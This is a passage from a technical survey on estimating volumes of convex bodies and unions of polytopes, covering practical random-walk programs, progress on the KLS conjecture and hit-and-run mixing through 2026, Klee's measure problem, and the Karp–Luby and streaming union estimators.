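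Practical programs use much shorter walks. *PolyVest*, the program by Ge and colleagues, combines nested balls with coordinate hit-and-run. It works from the largest body inwards, so it can reuse the points that land in a smaller body as a sample of that body. This saves over 70% of the time on many polytopes. PolyVest estimated the volume of a 20-dimensional cube in 4.5 seconds and a 40-dimensional cube in 73 seconds. Over 100 runs on a 40-dimensional polytope with 100 random inequalities, the standard deviation of its volume estimates was 5.8% of their mean.

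Exact computation is often faster than estimation in low dimensions. For the 10-dimensional cube, Lawrence's formula in VINCI took 0.008 seconds and PolyVest took 0.38. But Ge and colleagues found that for random polytopes given only by inequalities, this method was slower than PolyVest from around 15 dimensions because it had to list the vertices.

Cousins and Vempala's program uses Gaussians and ordinary hit-and-run, with a small trial sample to choose how far to widen the Gaussian. They tested it mostly on bodies with known volumes, with a target error of 20%. Some of their results follow. The spread is the standard deviation of single runs as a percentage of their mean, and the step counts include any steps used to round the body.

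| Body | Dimension | Mean estimate / true volume | Spread | Steps | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cube | 10 | 0.97 | 17% | 12,000 | 6.5 s |
| Cube | 100 | 0.97 | 17% | 2.1 million | 7.8 min |
| Half-ball | 100 | 0.98 | 20% | 1.7 million | 7.6 min |
| Regular simplex | 100 | 0.80 | 48% | 3.8 million | 14 min |
| Randomly distorted cube | 50 | 0.94 | 29% | 6.7 million | 19 min |
| Corner simplex | 50 | 0.86 | 69% | 7.2 million | 14 min |
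| Birkhoff polytope, 10 × 10 | 81 | 0.92 | 26% | 2.4 million | 9 min |

The corner simplex is the part of the positive orthant where the coordinates sum to at most 1. Rounding took about 90% of the steps for this body and the distorted cube.

Computing the exact volume of the Birkhoff polytope in the last row took the equivalent of almost 17 years. The program also estimated the volume for 15 × 15 matrices, in dimension 196, in about an hour and a half per run. *Efficient Random-Walk Methods for Approximating Polytope Volume* (Emiris and Fisikopoulos, 2013) gave estimates for sizes 11 to 15, which exact methods had not reached.

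The cube results suggest that the number of steps grows like n², more slowly than the proven n³ bound. The simplices are harder because most of their volume is near sharp corners, and hit-and-run takes a long time to enter or leave such a corner. For the corner simplex, only 70 of 200 runs came within 20% of the true volume.

Chalkis, Emiris and Fisikopoulos (2019), in *Practical volume estimation by a new annealing schedule for cooling convex bodies*, returned to nested bodies but chose their sizes with statistical tests so that each volume ratio falls in a preset range, which requires fewer phases than the fixed sequence of balls. They report that for polytopes given by inequalities, their code is faster than Emiris and Fisikopoulos's in every dimension, and faster than Cousins and Vempala's up to dimension 100. It also handles polytopes given by their vertices, although each step then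 requires solving two linear optimization problems. Given the 200 vertices of the 100-dimensional cross-polytope, which would take 2¹⁰⁰ inequalities to describe, the code estimated its volume in under seven minutes using only two balls.

### What shorter walks give up

These programs accept ε as an input but do not guarantee an (ε, δ)-approximation. Banerjee, Bal and colleagues (2026) point out in *Estimating the Volume of a Union of Convex Bodies* that practical tools stop their walks after a fixed number of steps, because the proven walk lengths are too long to run in practice, and so keep none of the proven guarantees. *volesti*, which describes an R package of such methods, likewise says that practical algorithms relax the theoretical guarantees.

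Some of the gap probably reflects loose proofs. According to *Approximate Integer Solution Counts over Linear Arithmetic Constraints* (2023), numerical studies found that n steps of coordinate hit-and-run between sampled points are enough for nearly uniform sampling in polytopes with dozens of dimensions. But these experiments don't prove that n steps are enough for every polytope.

The stopping rule in Cousins and Vempala's program is a further source of error. The program uses every point of the walk, although neighbouring points are strongly dependent, and ends a phase when the last 4n² + 500 running averages agree closely. The averages can agree too early, before the walk has reached an important part of the body. Cousins and Vempala acknowledge this risk and say they chose the window from experiments in up to 100 dimensions with target errors of 10% to 20%.

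Averaging repeated runs reduces random error but not a bias that all the runs share. Averaging groups of ten runs raised the share of corner-simplex estimates within 20% of the truth from 35% to 65%. But for the 100-dimensional regular simplex, the mean of 100 runs was still about 20% too low. The runs had a spread of 48%, so the random error in their mean would typically be only about 5%, and most of the shortfall is bias. All the means in the table are too low, and Cousins and Vempala suggest that their estimates tend to approach the true volume from below.

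Estimates can be checked for consistency even when the true volume is unknown. Ge and colleagues cut random polytopes in two with a hyperplane and compared the estimated volumes of the parts with that of the whole. In 40 dimensions, the average estimates for the two parts added up to within 0.23% of the average for the whole. This check can miss a bias that scales all three estimates by the same factor.

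## The KLS conjecture and faster mixing, 1995 to 2026

The mixing bounds for the ball walk and hit-and-run depend on the radius or diameter of the body, which can be misleading in high dimension. A cube in isotropic position has sides of length √12 ≈ 3.46 in every dimension, so a walk never has to travel further than that along any axis. But the cube's diameter in n dimensions is √(12n), which is about 35 when n = 100. In 1995, Kannan, Lovász and Simonovits conjectured that a constant can replace the diameter for isotropic bodies. *An O(1) Bound for the KLS Constant* (Song and Zhang, 2026) proved this, which is known as the KLS conjecture.

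### Flat cuts and curved cuts

A body has a bottleneck if a surface can cut it in two with a low ratio of the cut's area to the volume of the smaller part. For the isotropic cube, a flat cut across the middle has ratio 2/√12 ≈ 0.577 in every dimension, and no curved cut has a lower ratio. The isoperimetric inequality based on the diameter guarantees only a ratio of at least 0.577/√n, which is 0.058 in 100 dimensions.

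Flat cuts are easy to analyse in any isotropic body because their ratio depends only on how a random point is distributed in the direction perpendicular to the cut, which is a one-dimensional problem. The ratio is always at least 0.577, the cube's value. Under the KLS conjecture, a curved cut can improve on the best flat cut by at most a constant factor that is the same for every body and dimension.

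The precise statement covers all log-concave densities, meaning those whose logarithm is a concave function. Examples are the uniform density on a convex body and a Gaussian restricted to one. For an isotropic log-concave density μ, define ψ(μ) by

1/ψ(μ) = the lowest ratio, over all cuts, of the area of the cut to the volume of the smaller part,

where μ weights both area and volume. The KLS constant ψₙ is the largest value of ψ(μ) in n dimensions, and the conjecture is that ψₙ stays below a fixed number for all n.

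An equivalent form uses the Poincaré constant C(μ), the smallest number C such that

Var f(X) ≤ C · E|∇f(X)|²

for every smooth function f, where X is a random point with density μ. A function that is flat on each side of a bottleneck and changes only inside it has a large variance but a small average slope, so a bottleneck makes C large. For f(x) = x₁ both sides of the inequality equal 1 apart from the factor C, so C is at least 1. For the isotropic cube it is 12/π² ≈ 1.22 in every dimension. Letwin (2026), in *The KLS constant is O(log¹ᐟ⁴ n)*, records that ψ(μ)² always lies between C(μ)/4 and π·C(μ), so if one of the two constants is bounded, so is the other.

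For a body that is not isotropic, the conjecture implies that C is at most a constant times the largest variance in any direction. Bizeul, Klartag and Lehec (2026), in *Presenting a proof of the Kannan-Lovász-Simonovits conjecture*, contrast this with the older bound, the squared diameter divided by π². The diameter depends only on the points that are farthest apart, even if little of the body's volume lies near them. For an isotropic simplex, the squared diameter grows like n².

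### From the constant to the mixing time

In the conductance argument for the ball walk, ψ can replace the diameter. With steps of length 1/√n, most crossings of a cut start in a layer about 1/n thick, which contains at least about 1/(nψ) of the smaller part's volume. The conductance is thus about 1/(nψ), and the walk mixes from a warm start in about n²ψ² steps.

The table gives the successive bounds on ψₙ and the resulting number of steps, ignoring constant factors. An exponent written o(1) tends to zero as n grows. Some improvements were small. For example, *A Slightly Improved Bound for the KLS Constant* (Jambulapati, Lee and Vempala, 2022) lowered an exponent from 5 to 3.2226.

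| Date | Mathematicians | Bound on ψₙ | Ball walk steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1995 | Kannan, Lovász and Simonovits | n¹ᐟ² | n³ |
| 2011 | Bobkov; Guédon and Milman | n⁵ᐟ¹² | n¹⁷ᐟ⁶ |
| 2013 | Eldan; Guédon and Milman | n¹ᐟ³ (log n)¹ᐟ² | n⁸ᐟ³ log n |
| 2017 | Lee and Vempala | n¹ᐟ⁴ | n⁵ᐟ² |
| 2021 | Chen | nᵒ⁽¹⁾ | n²⁺ᵒ⁽¹⁾ |
| 2022 | Klartag and Lehec | (log n)⁵ | n² (log n)¹⁰ |
| 2022 | Jambulapati and colleagues | (log n)³·²²²⁶ | n² (log n)⁶·⁴⁵ |
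| 2023 | Klartag | (log n)¹ᐟ² | n² log n |
| July 2026 | Letwin | (log n)¹ᐟ⁴ | n² (log n)¹ᐟ² |
| October 2026 | Song and Zhang | constant | n² |

These are statements about very large n. If all the hidden constants were 1, (log n)⁵ would be smaller than n¹ᐟ⁴ only for n above about 10³⁹.

### Stochastic localization

Most of the progress since 2013 has relied on stochastic localization, which Ronen Eldan introduced. The older localization argument cuts a body with hyperplanes until only needles remain, whereas Eldan's method changes the density gradually and at random. At each instant, it picks a random direction u and multiplies the density at every point x by 1 + η(x − a)·u, where a is the current mean and η is tiny. This shifts a little weight in the direction u. The opposite shift is equally likely, so the average density over all outcomes stays the same.

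In a common version of the process, the shifts up to time t multiply the original density by a factor proportional to exp(c·x − t|x|²/2), where c is a random vector. The new density is at least as concentrated as a Gaussian with variance 1/t, so every cut has a ratio of at least about √t.

This gives a bound for the original density. For any cut, the weighted area averaged over all outcomes equals the original area. In each outcome, the area is at least about √t times the weight of the smaller part. So if both parts usually keep a substantial fraction of their weight until time t, the original ratio of the area to the smaller part's weight is also at least about √t, and ψ is at most about 1/√t.

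The longer the process can run, the better the bound. But all the weight may move to one side of the cut, and this happens faster if the density is wide in some direction, so the proofs have to control the covariance. Yin Tat Lee and Santosh Vempala controlled it until about t = 1/√n, which gives ψ ≤ n¹ᐟ⁴. Yuansi Chen controlled it long enough to get the first bound that grows more slowly than any fixed power of n.

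Bo'az Klartag then improved the estimate for the final density. A classical inequality bounds the Poincaré constant of a log-concave density with the extra factor exp(−t|x|²/2) by 1/t. Klartag proved that this constant is also at most √(v/t), where v is the density's largest variance in any direction. If v = 1 and t = 0.01, this lowers the bound from 100 to 10.

### Removing the last logarithms

How fast the covariance can change depends on third moments. For a unit vector θ, let M be the matrix with entries E[(X·θ)XᵢXⱼ], and let |M| be the square root of the sum of its squared entries. Klartag's argument bounds C by a constant times κ√(log n), where κ is the largest possible value of |M|.

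Letwin proved that κ is at most √8. The main step is the inequality Var(X·MX) ≤ 8|M|², which holds for every symmetric matrix M and is sharp when the coordinates of X are independent exponential variables, shifted to have mean zero. The rest is short. By the definition of M,

|M|² = E[(X·θ)(X·MX)].

Since X·θ has mean zero and variance 1, the right-hand side is at most the standard deviation of X·MX, which is at most √8·|M|. Dividing by |M| gives the bound on κ. C is then at most a constant times √(log n), and ψ is at most a constant times (log n)¹ᐟ⁴.

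Letwin's inequality concerns quadratic functions. To remove the remaining logarithm, Song and Zhang used estimates for polynomials of higher degree. Bizeul and colleagues present a proof based on a criterion from their paper. Let f be a function with E f(X)² = 1, and let F(z) be the average of f under the density obtained by multiplying the original density at each x by e^(z·x) and rescaling to total weight 1. By the criterion, C is at most a constant times R² if, for every such f and every d ≥ 1, the degree-d Taylor coefficients of F at z = 0 have total size at most Rᵈ.

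The coefficients of degree 1 form the vector E[f(X)X], whose length is at most 1 for an isotropic density. Those of degree 2 form the matrix E[f(X)(XXᵀ − I)]/2, whose size is at most √2 by Letwin's inequality. For higher degrees, Bizeul and colleagues use cumulants, combinations of moments that begin with the mean, the covariance and the third central moment. In stochastic localization, the random change in each cumulant involves the next one, so induction can extend a bound from one order to the next, starting from Letwin's third-moment bound.

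The proof of the criterion starts with a function f for which the Poincaré inequality is an equality, so that E|∇f|² = 1/C. It then uses f to build a sequence of functions whose mean squared gradients decrease to zero. The decrease at each step is the squared length of a mean gradient, which the Taylor coefficients control. Once the mean squared gradient has fallen below half its initial value, the decreases add up to more than 1/(2C). If C were much larger than R², the bounds on the coefficients would make the sum too small.

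Song and Zhang's first version, of 1 October 2026, still had a factor of 4^(log* n) in the bound on ψₙ, but their second version removed the factor three days later. The term log* n is the number of times one must take the logarithm to bring n down to 1 or less. It grows without limit, but so slowly that it is 3 for a million and at most 4 for any n with fewer than 1.6 million digits.

Balasubramanian and Kasiviswanathan (2026), in *A Dimension-Free Bound on the Poincaré Constant of Isotropic Log-Concave Measures*, gave a concurrent proof with an explicit constant, C ≤ 25. They bound the polynomial coefficients by finding the density and the function that together maximize a certain ratio, then studying the effect of slightly changing either one. They do not use stochastic localization. The exponential distribution has C = 4, so the best possible constant lies between 4 and 25. By Letwin's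 comparison, C ≤ 25 implies that every cut of an isotropic convex body has a ratio of at least 0.11.

AI systems contributed substantially to these proofs. Bizeul and colleagues credit ChatGPT with most of the proofs and ideas in their paper. They say they mostly worked to understand the proofs and improve the exposition, although they suggested one construction themselves. Balasubramanian and Kasiviswanathan, who worked with several AI models, proposed the joint maximization, and AI helped turn it into a proof and suggested the polynomial coefficients. Letwin reports that ChatGPT 5.6 Pro pointed out a special case of the main estimate and wrote the technical arguments in the appendix.

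### Hit-and-run in about n² steps

Each new bound on ψ improved the mixing bound for the ball walk but not for hit-and-run, because the hit-and-run proof used a different isoperimetric inequality that was already the best possible. In August 2026, Kook and Vempala connected hit-and-run directly to the Poincaré constant.

Their result concerns the walk's spectral gap. Let X be a uniform random point in the body and Y the walk's next point. The spectral gap λ is the largest number such that

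½ · E(f(X) − f(Y))² ≥ λ · Var f(X)

for every function f. If λ is small, some function varies a lot over the body but changes little in a typical step, so the walk mixes slowly. To measure the distance from uniform, let q be the walk's current density divided by the uniform density, and take the mean of (q(X) − 1)². After N steps, this distance has shrunk at least by a factor of e^(−2λN).

For a convex body that contains a unit ball, as every isotropic body does, Kook and Vempala proved that λ is at least of order

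- 1/(n²C) for hit-and-run,
- 1/(n³C) for coordinate hit-and-run.

Hit-and-run therefore needs about n²C·log(M/ε) steps, where M is the initial distance and ε is the target distance. Since C is now known to be bounded for isotropic bodies, the walk takes about n² steps from a warm start, and the coordinate version takes about n³. The older bound for hit-and-run was n²R². For the isotropic cube in 100 dimensions, R² is 300 and C is 1.22, so the new bound is about 250 times lower, ignoring constants. The two bounds agree for a long cylinder, where C is of order R².

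### The dual-certificate proof

The proof is easiest to follow for coordinate hit-and-run. Let f have mean zero, let Aᵢf be the average of f along the chord parallel to axis i, and let Dᵢ = f − Aᵢf. The left-hand side of the spectral-gap inequality is then (1/n)·Σ E(Dᵢ²), and we must show that it is not much smaller than E(f²).

The certificate is a vector field u = (u₁, …, uₙ) that is zero on the boundary of the body and whose divergence, ∂₁u₁ + … + ∂ₙuₙ, equals f. One can picture u as a flow that carries material from places where f is positive to places where it is negative, without crossing the boundary. Because uᵢ is zero at both ends of every chord, ∂ᵢuᵢ averages to zero along each chord parallel to axis i. Subtracting Aᵢf, which is constant on such a chord, therefore changes nothing in the second step below:

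E(f²) = Σ E(f·∂ᵢuᵢ) = Σ E(Dᵢ·∂ᵢuᵢ).

The Cauchy–Schwarz inequality bounds the square of the last sum by the product of Σ E(Dᵢ²) and Σ E((∂ᵢuᵢ)²). If we can choose u so that the second factor is at most B·E(f²), then E(f²) ≤ B·Σ E(Dᵢ²), so λ ≥ 1/(nB).

The remaining step is to find a flow that is not too steep. Kook and Vempala use a known result that bounds B by a variant of the Poincaré constant that gives less weight to slopes near the boundary. They prove that this variant is at most of order n²C. In high dimension, a typical point is only about 1/n from the boundary, which suggests why the factor n² appears. The resulting bound for the coordinate walk is 1/(n³C). The same vector field works for ordinary hit-and-run, where averaging over all directions instead of n axes improves the bound by a factor of n. GPT 5.6 Pro suggested a preliminary version of this technique under the first author's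 guidance.

Ruizhe Zhang's *Hit-and-Run Mixes as Fast as the Ball Walk* (2026), from the same month, proved a similar bound using conductance. For an isotropic body and a starting density at most M times the uniform one, hit-and-run comes within ε of uniform in about n²ψ²·log³(M/ε) steps. Earlier conductance proofs reduced the problem to a single needle and had to allow for the longest possible one. Zhang averages over all the needles and uses the typical spread of the volume along them, which the Poincaré constant controls.

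Yuansi Chen and Eldan had already proved a bound of order n²ψ², but with a factor of (M/ε)¹¹. For M = 10 and ε = 0.1, that factor is 10²², while log³(M/ε) is about 98. Zhang's bound also covers densities of the form e^(−b·x), such as those in Lovász and Vempala's annealing algorithm. If each phase's density is nearly isotropic, the steps per point fall from n³ to n², which would reduce the algorithm's total from n⁴ to n³.

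### In-and-Out and cold starts

From a single starting point, hit-and-run still needs about n³ steps on an isotropic body, because log M then contributes a factor of about n. The fastest known way to reach a random point from a cold start combines Gaussian cooling with In-and-Out, a walk that Kook, Vempala and Matthew Zhang introduced in 2024.

Each step of In-and-Out first adds Gaussian noise with variance h in every coordinate to the current point x, giving a point y that may lie outside the body. It then draws points from a Gaussian with the same variance centred at y until one lands in the body, and moves there. If x is uniformly distributed over the body, the accepted point is drawn from the exact distribution of x given y, so it is uniform too.

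A suitable h is about 1/n². The noise then moves the point about 1/n in any one direction, which is also the point's typical distance from the boundary. So y is rarely far outside, and a few draws are usually enough. Each step divides the distance from uniform, measured as for hit-and-run, by at least (1 + h/C)², so the walk needs about C/h = n²C steps, like the ball walk. It also needs a warm start, since the second stage can take very many draws from a badly placed x. But the starting density only has to be close to the target on average, whereas the ball walk's proof requires a bound at every point.

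This weaker requirement allows the variance σ² in Gaussian cooling to grow faster. If σ² grows by a fraction α in one phase, the exponent |X|²/(2σ²) changes by about α|X|²/(2σ²). Rescaling the density cancels any change that is the same for every point, so only the spread of |X|² matters. While σ² is at most 1, the mean of |X|² can be as large as nσ², but its standard deviation is at most 2√n·σ². So α can be about 1/√n, instead of the 1/n in the original schedule. Doubling σ² then takes about √n phases of n² queries each, or n²·⁵ queries in total.

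When σ² is above 1, each point takes about σ²n² steps, so the number of phases has to fall to about √n/σ² per doubling. That many phases are enough if the standard deviation of |X|² stays of order √n. This condition is called a thin-shell bound because it puts nearly all the points at almost the same distance from the origin. Chen and Klartag proved in 2026 that the variance of |X|² is at most 8n for an isotropic body, but the cooling schedule needs a similar bound for the restricted Gaussians. With that bound, each doubling again takes about n²·⁵ queries. Kook and Vempala reach this total for nearly isotropic bodies in *Thin-Shell Stability of Gaussian Cooling*.

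### Rounding and volume

Gaussian cooling estimates the volume of a well-rounded body in about n³/ε² queries, but rounding a body beforehand used to take about n⁴. In 2020, He Jia, Aditi Laddha, Lee and Vempala announced an algorithm that rounds any convex body in about n³ψ² queries and estimates its volume in about n³ψ²/ε².

Their algorithm alternates between sampling and stretching. When the body contains a ball of radius r, sampling one random point takes about n³ψ²/r² queries. About r² points are enough to find the directions in which the body is still too narrow, and the algorithm stretches it along those directions. The two factors of r² cancel, so each round takes about n³ψ² queries. Each round roughly doubles r, so a logarithmic number of rounds brings r up to √n.

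With ψ constant, the announced total becomes n³/ε². Zhang gives a higher total for the 2026 version of the paper, n³·⁵ψ² + n³/ε², which becomes n³·⁵ + n³/ε². If the hidden constants are equal, the first term, which is for rounding, is larger only when n exceeds 1/ε⁴, or 10,000 dimensions for an error of 10%. In both totals, the proof of the KLS conjecture removes only a factor that was already small, because Klartag had shown that ψ² is at most a constant times log n, and log n is 4.6 in 100 dimensions.

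Quantum computers could need fewer queries. In 2019, Shouvanik Chakrabarti, Andrew Childs and colleagues gave a quantum algorithm that uses about n³ + n²·⁵/ε queries and proved that any quantum algorithm needs at least about √n + 1/ε. Luis Rademacher and Vempala proved in 2006 that ordinary randomized algorithms need at least about n² queries. Even for well-rounded bodies, the best known algorithm uses about n times that many.

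## The volume of a union of boxes or polytopes, 1977 to 2026

The algorithms above measure one convex body at a time, but a violating region usually consists of many polytopes. Their volumes add up to the total only if the polytopes do not overlap. Polytopes from different linear regions share at most a boundary, but polytopes from the same region can overlap. For example, if an ACAS Xu network must give "clear of conflict" the lowest score, it fails whenever any of the other four scores is lower, so a single linear region can contribute four overlapping polytopes. Logical formulas that join inequalities with "and" and "or" can produce far more overlap.

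Inclusion–exclusion, the method behind the earlier formula for a cube cut by one inequality, corrects for overlaps by alternately adding and subtracting the volumes of intersections. It has one term for every non-empty set of pieces, so M pieces give 2ᴹ − 1 terms, or about 10¹⁵ for 50 pieces.

The alternating signs also make the formula very sensitive to errors. For 50 identical pieces of volume 1, the intersections of 25 pieces contribute about 1.3 × 10¹⁴ in total, although the union has volume 1. Estimating each term to within 1% would therefore be useless.

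### Exact algorithms for boxes

In 1977 Victor Klee asked how quickly one can compute the length of a union of M intervals on a line. He gave a method that takes about M log M steps, and Michael Fredman and Bruce Weide later proved that this is the best possible. Klee's measure problem is the same question for boxes in n dimensions with sides parallel to the axes.

In the plane, one can compute the area of a union of M rectangles by sweeping a vertical line from left to right. The length of the line that the rectangles cover changes only where a rectangle begins or ends, so the sweep stops at most 2M times. For the squares [0, 2] × [0, 2] and [1, 3] × [1, 3], the covered length is 2 between x = 0 and x = 1, 3 between x = 1 and x = 2, and 2 between x = 2 and x = 3, so the area of the union is 2 + 3 + 2 = 7. A search tree can update the covered length in about log M steps at each stop, so the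 whole sweep takes about M log M steps.

In three dimensions, the sweep uses a plane and solves a two-dimensional problem at each stop. Every further dimension multiplies the work by about M, so Jon Bentley's 1977 sweep algorithm takes about Mⁿ⁻¹ log M steps. In 1988, Mark Overmars and Chee-Keng Yap reduced this to about Mⁿᐟ² log M. For 1,000 boxes in five dimensions, ignoring the logarithms, their algorithm takes about 3 × 10⁷ steps instead of 10¹².

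Chan, in *Klee's Measure Problem Made Easy*, removed the logarithm with a simpler algorithm. It starts with a large box, the cell, and computes the volume inside it that the given boxes leave uncovered. It then repeats two operations:

- **Simplify.** Some boxes cross the cell completely in every direction but one, like a shelf across a cupboard. The algorithm removes each of these slabs and closes the gap, which leaves the uncovered volume unchanged.
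- **Cut.** The algorithm divides the cell in two with a hyperplane perpendicular to one axis, then treats each half in the same way, using the next axis for the next cut.

After the first operation, every remaining box has a face of dimension n − 2 that passes through the cell. Such a face, which is an edge in three dimensions, has fixed values in two of the n coordinates. If each cut goes through the median, two out of every n successive cuts halve the number of faces of a given kind in each part. A cut therefore reduces the number of faces by a factor of 4¹ᐟⁿ on average, and Chan assigns weights to the faces so that every cut achieves this. Reducing N faces to a constant number takes about (n/2) · log₂ N rounds of cutting. Each round doubles the number of cells, so the algorithm ends with about Nⁿᐟ² cells.

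The exponent n/2 is hard to beat because an algorithm that computes the volume of a union of boxes can also decide whether a graph with N vertices contains n vertices that are all joined to one another. A point in the cube [0, N]ⁿ selects n vertices, one through the whole-number part of each coordinate. For every two coordinates and every pair of vertices that are not joined, including each vertex paired with itself, we add a box that covers the points selecting those vertices in those coordinates. The boxes leave part of the cube uncovered exactly when the graph contains n vertices that are all joined. For fixed n, the number of boxes M grows like N². Chan notes that, without fast matrix multiplication, the best known methods for the graph problem take about Nⁿ steps, which is Mⁿᐟ².

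In *Combinatorial Designs Meet Hypercliques*, Gorbachev and Künnemann (2023) derived further lower bounds in four or more dimensions from a conjecture about a version of this problem in which edges join three vertices. These bounds no longer rest on an accepted assumption, because *The Hyperclique Hypothesis is False* (2026) disputes that conjecture.

Some families of boxes allow faster algorithms. Chan's method for cubes of any sizes takes about M⁽ⁿ⁺¹⁾ᐟ³ steps, ignoring logarithmic factors, so the exponent still grows with the dimension.

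### Hardness when the dimension grows

Bringmann and Friedrich (2008), in *Approximating the volume of unions and intersections of high-dimensional geometric objects*, proved that Klee's measure problem is #P-hard when the dimension is part of the input. Their proof starts with a logical formula such as

(x₁ or x₂) and (x₂ or x₃),

where every condition is a list of variables of which at least one must be true. Counting the assignments that satisfy such formulas is #P-hard. For each condition, they build a box with one corner at the origin. Its side has length 1 for the variables in the condition and 2 for the others. The example gives boxes with sides (1, 1, 2) and (2, 1, 1).

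The union of these boxes consists of unit cubes, one for each assignment that makes the formula false. In the example, the boxes each have volume 2 and share one unit cube, so the union has volume 3. So three of the eight assignments make the formula false and five satisfy it. The volume of a single box is the product of its side lengths, and the problem is hard only because the boxes overlap.

### The Karp–Luby estimator

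Random points in a surrounding box can estimate a union's volume, but they are as inefficient as they were for a single body if the union fills a tiny part of the box. Richard Karp and Michael Luby found a better way in 1983, when they were studying how to count the solutions of logical formulas and estimate the reliability of networks. Their estimator draws its points from the pieces themselves:

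1. Compute the volumes V₁, …, Vₘ of the M pieces (so m = M) and their sum V.
2. Pick a piece at random, with probability proportional to its volume.
3. Draw a uniformly random point x in that piece.
4. Count the pieces that contain x. If there are k(x) of them, record the weight 1/k(x).
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4, and multiply the average weight by V.

For example, the rectangles [0, 2] × [0, 1] and [1, 3] × [0, 1] each have area 2, so V = 4. Whichever rectangle the estimator picks, the point has a 50% chance of landing in the shared square [1, 2] × [0, 1]. It gets weight 1/2 there and weight 1 elsewhere. The average weight is 3/4, so the estimate is 4 × 3/4 = 3, the area of the union.

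The weights correct for the estimator being more likely to draw a point that lies in several pieces. The estimator picks piece i with probability Vᵢ/V and draws a uniform point in it, which has density 1/Vᵢ, so each piece that contains x contributes 1/V to the density at x. The k(x) pieces that contain x therefore contribute k(x)/V in total. Multiplying by the weight 1/k(x) leaves 1/V at every point of the union, so the mean weight is U/V, where U is the volume of the union.

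This mean is at least 1/M, because the union is at least as large as the largest piece, which has volume at least V/M. Since the weights lie between 0 and 1, their variance is at most their mean, so the average of N weights has a typical relative error of at most √(M/N). About M/ε² points are therefore enough for a typical relative error of ε. For 50 pieces and an error of 10%, that is 5,000 points, compared with 10¹⁵ terms in inclusion–exclusion. The dimension affects the time to draw and test each point, but not the number of points needed.

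Counting the pieces that contain x still takes M membership tests for each point. In 1989 Karp, Luby and Neal Madras replaced the count with tests of randomly chosen pieces, stopping at the first that contains x. If this takes t tests, t/M equals 1/k(x) on average, so it can serve as the weight. The total is about M/ε² tests whether the pieces hardly overlap or all coincide. In the first case, about 1/ε² points are enough, but each takes about M tests. In the second, each point takes only one test, but the algorithm needs about M/ε² points.

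An estimate of a union's volume can have a small relative error and still give a large relative error for the volume left uncovered. If violations fill between 99.8% and 99.9% of an input box, these bounds differ by only about 0.1% in relative terms, but the safe part could be anywhere from 0.1% to 0.2% of the box, a factor of two. Bringmann and Friedrich recall that even deciding whether a set of boxes leaves any point uncovered is NP-hard, so probably no efficient method can estimate the uncovered volume with a small relative error.

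### Whether fewer tests could be enough

For 35 years nobody improved the M/ε² bound. Bringmann, Larsen and colleagues proved in *Approximating Klee's Measure Problem and a Lower Bound for Union Volume Estimation* (2024) that an algorithm cannot improve it if it learns about the pieces only from their volumes, random points in them and membership tests. This limit holds even when the pieces are polygons of equal area in the plane.

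In their construction, every polygon contains the same large band, so most random points land in the band and give no information. The areas that determine the volume of the union lie outside the band. The construction cuts each of these areas into M strips and distributes the strips at random among the polygons. An algorithm that tests a point in a strip must try about M polygons before it finds the one that contains the point.

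With boxes, an algorithm can also read the corner coordinates. Bringmann and colleagues used this to reduce the running time for a fixed dimension to about (M + 1/ε²)(log M)²ⁿ⁺¹. They group boxes of similar shape, because boxes of very different shapes can overlap only in a small part of their union. However, the logarithmic factor is so large that in three dimensions, with natural logarithms and no hidden constants, the new bound can be smaller than M/ε² only for more than about two billion boxes.

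### Convex bodies with approximate oracles

The Karp–Luby estimator assumes exact volumes and exactly uniform points. Both are easy to obtain for boxes, but for high-dimensional polytopes one usually has only estimated volumes and points from a random walk. Bringmann and Friedrich showed that the method still works if the errors are small enough. To estimate the union to within a factor of 1 ± ε, with probability at least 3/4, it is sufficient that

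- each volume has a relative error of at most ε²/(47M),
- the density of the random points differs from the uniform density by at most ε²/(47M) everywhere,
- the membership tests are wrong on at most a fraction ε²/(47M²) of each body's volume.

These conditions are strict. For ten bodies and a target error of 10%, each volume must be accurate to about 0.002%. The time needed to estimate a convex body's volume grows with the inverse square of the allowed error, so the total grows much faster than M. Using the n⁴ volume algorithm of Lovász and Vempala, Bringmann and Friedrich obtain a bound of about

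(M³n³/ε⁴) · (n + 1/ε²)

membership queries, apart from logarithms. The bound is polynomial, but it is far larger than the M/ε² tests needed with exact oracles.

The condition on the random points also differs from the usual guarantee for random walks, because it limits the error in the density at every point. A mixing theorem typically limits the total variation distance, the largest difference between the probabilities that the walk's distribution and the uniform distribution assign to the same set. A walk can be close to uniform in total variation and still almost never visit some small part of the body.

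### Pieces that arrive one at a time

Karp and Luby's method needs all the pieces at the start, because it uses their total volume V and goes back to earlier pieces to test membership. This is inconvenient when a program generates millions of pieces and cannot store them. *Estimating Size of the Union of Sets in Streaming Model* (Meel, Vinodchandran and Chakraborty, 2026) gives an algorithm that processes each piece once and then discards it. The paper first appeared in 2021, and the 2026 revision corrects errors in the proofs and adds a version for the proof checker Lean.

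The algorithm works with finite sets, such as the grid points in a box. It keeps a sample in which every element of the union so far should appear with the same probability p. When a new set arrives, it does the following:

1. It deletes from the sample every element that belongs to the new set.
2. It adds each element of the new set with probability p.
3. If the sample would become too large, it halves p and discards each sampled element with probability 1/2.

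At the end, the number of sampled elements divided by p is the estimate.

If we divide the two rectangles from the earlier example into squares with sides of 0.1, each rectangle contains 200 squares and the union contains 300. With p = 0.1, the sample from the first rectangle has about 20 squares. When the second rectangle arrives, the algorithm deletes the 10 or so that lie in the overlap and adds about 20 new ones. The sample then has about 30 squares, which gives an estimate of about 30/0.1 = 300 for the union. Without the deletion, squares in the overlap would have two chances to enter the sample, and the estimate would be too high.

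The sample needs only about log(M/δ)/ε² elements, however large the sets are. For boxes, Meel and colleagues developed the first streaming algorithm whose time per box grows only linearly with the dimension. Srikanta Tirthapura and David Woodruff had earlier announced such an algorithm but withdrew the claim.

### Volumes of formulas in linear arithmetic

A formula in linear real arithmetic combines linear inequalities with "and", "or" and "not". Its solutions form a union of polytopes. *A Tool for Computing and Estimating the Volume of the Solution Space* (2015) describes VolCE, an early program that computes the volume of this union exactly for medium-sized formulas and estimates it for larger ones.

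Later programs such as SharpSMT cut the solutions into disjoint polytopes so that they can add the volumes. This can produce a very large number of polytopes. In *Efficient Volume Computation for SMT Formulas*, Shaw, Sarkar and Meel (2025) found a formula whose solutions form 7 overlapping polytopes but which existing methods split into 20,595 disjoint ones.

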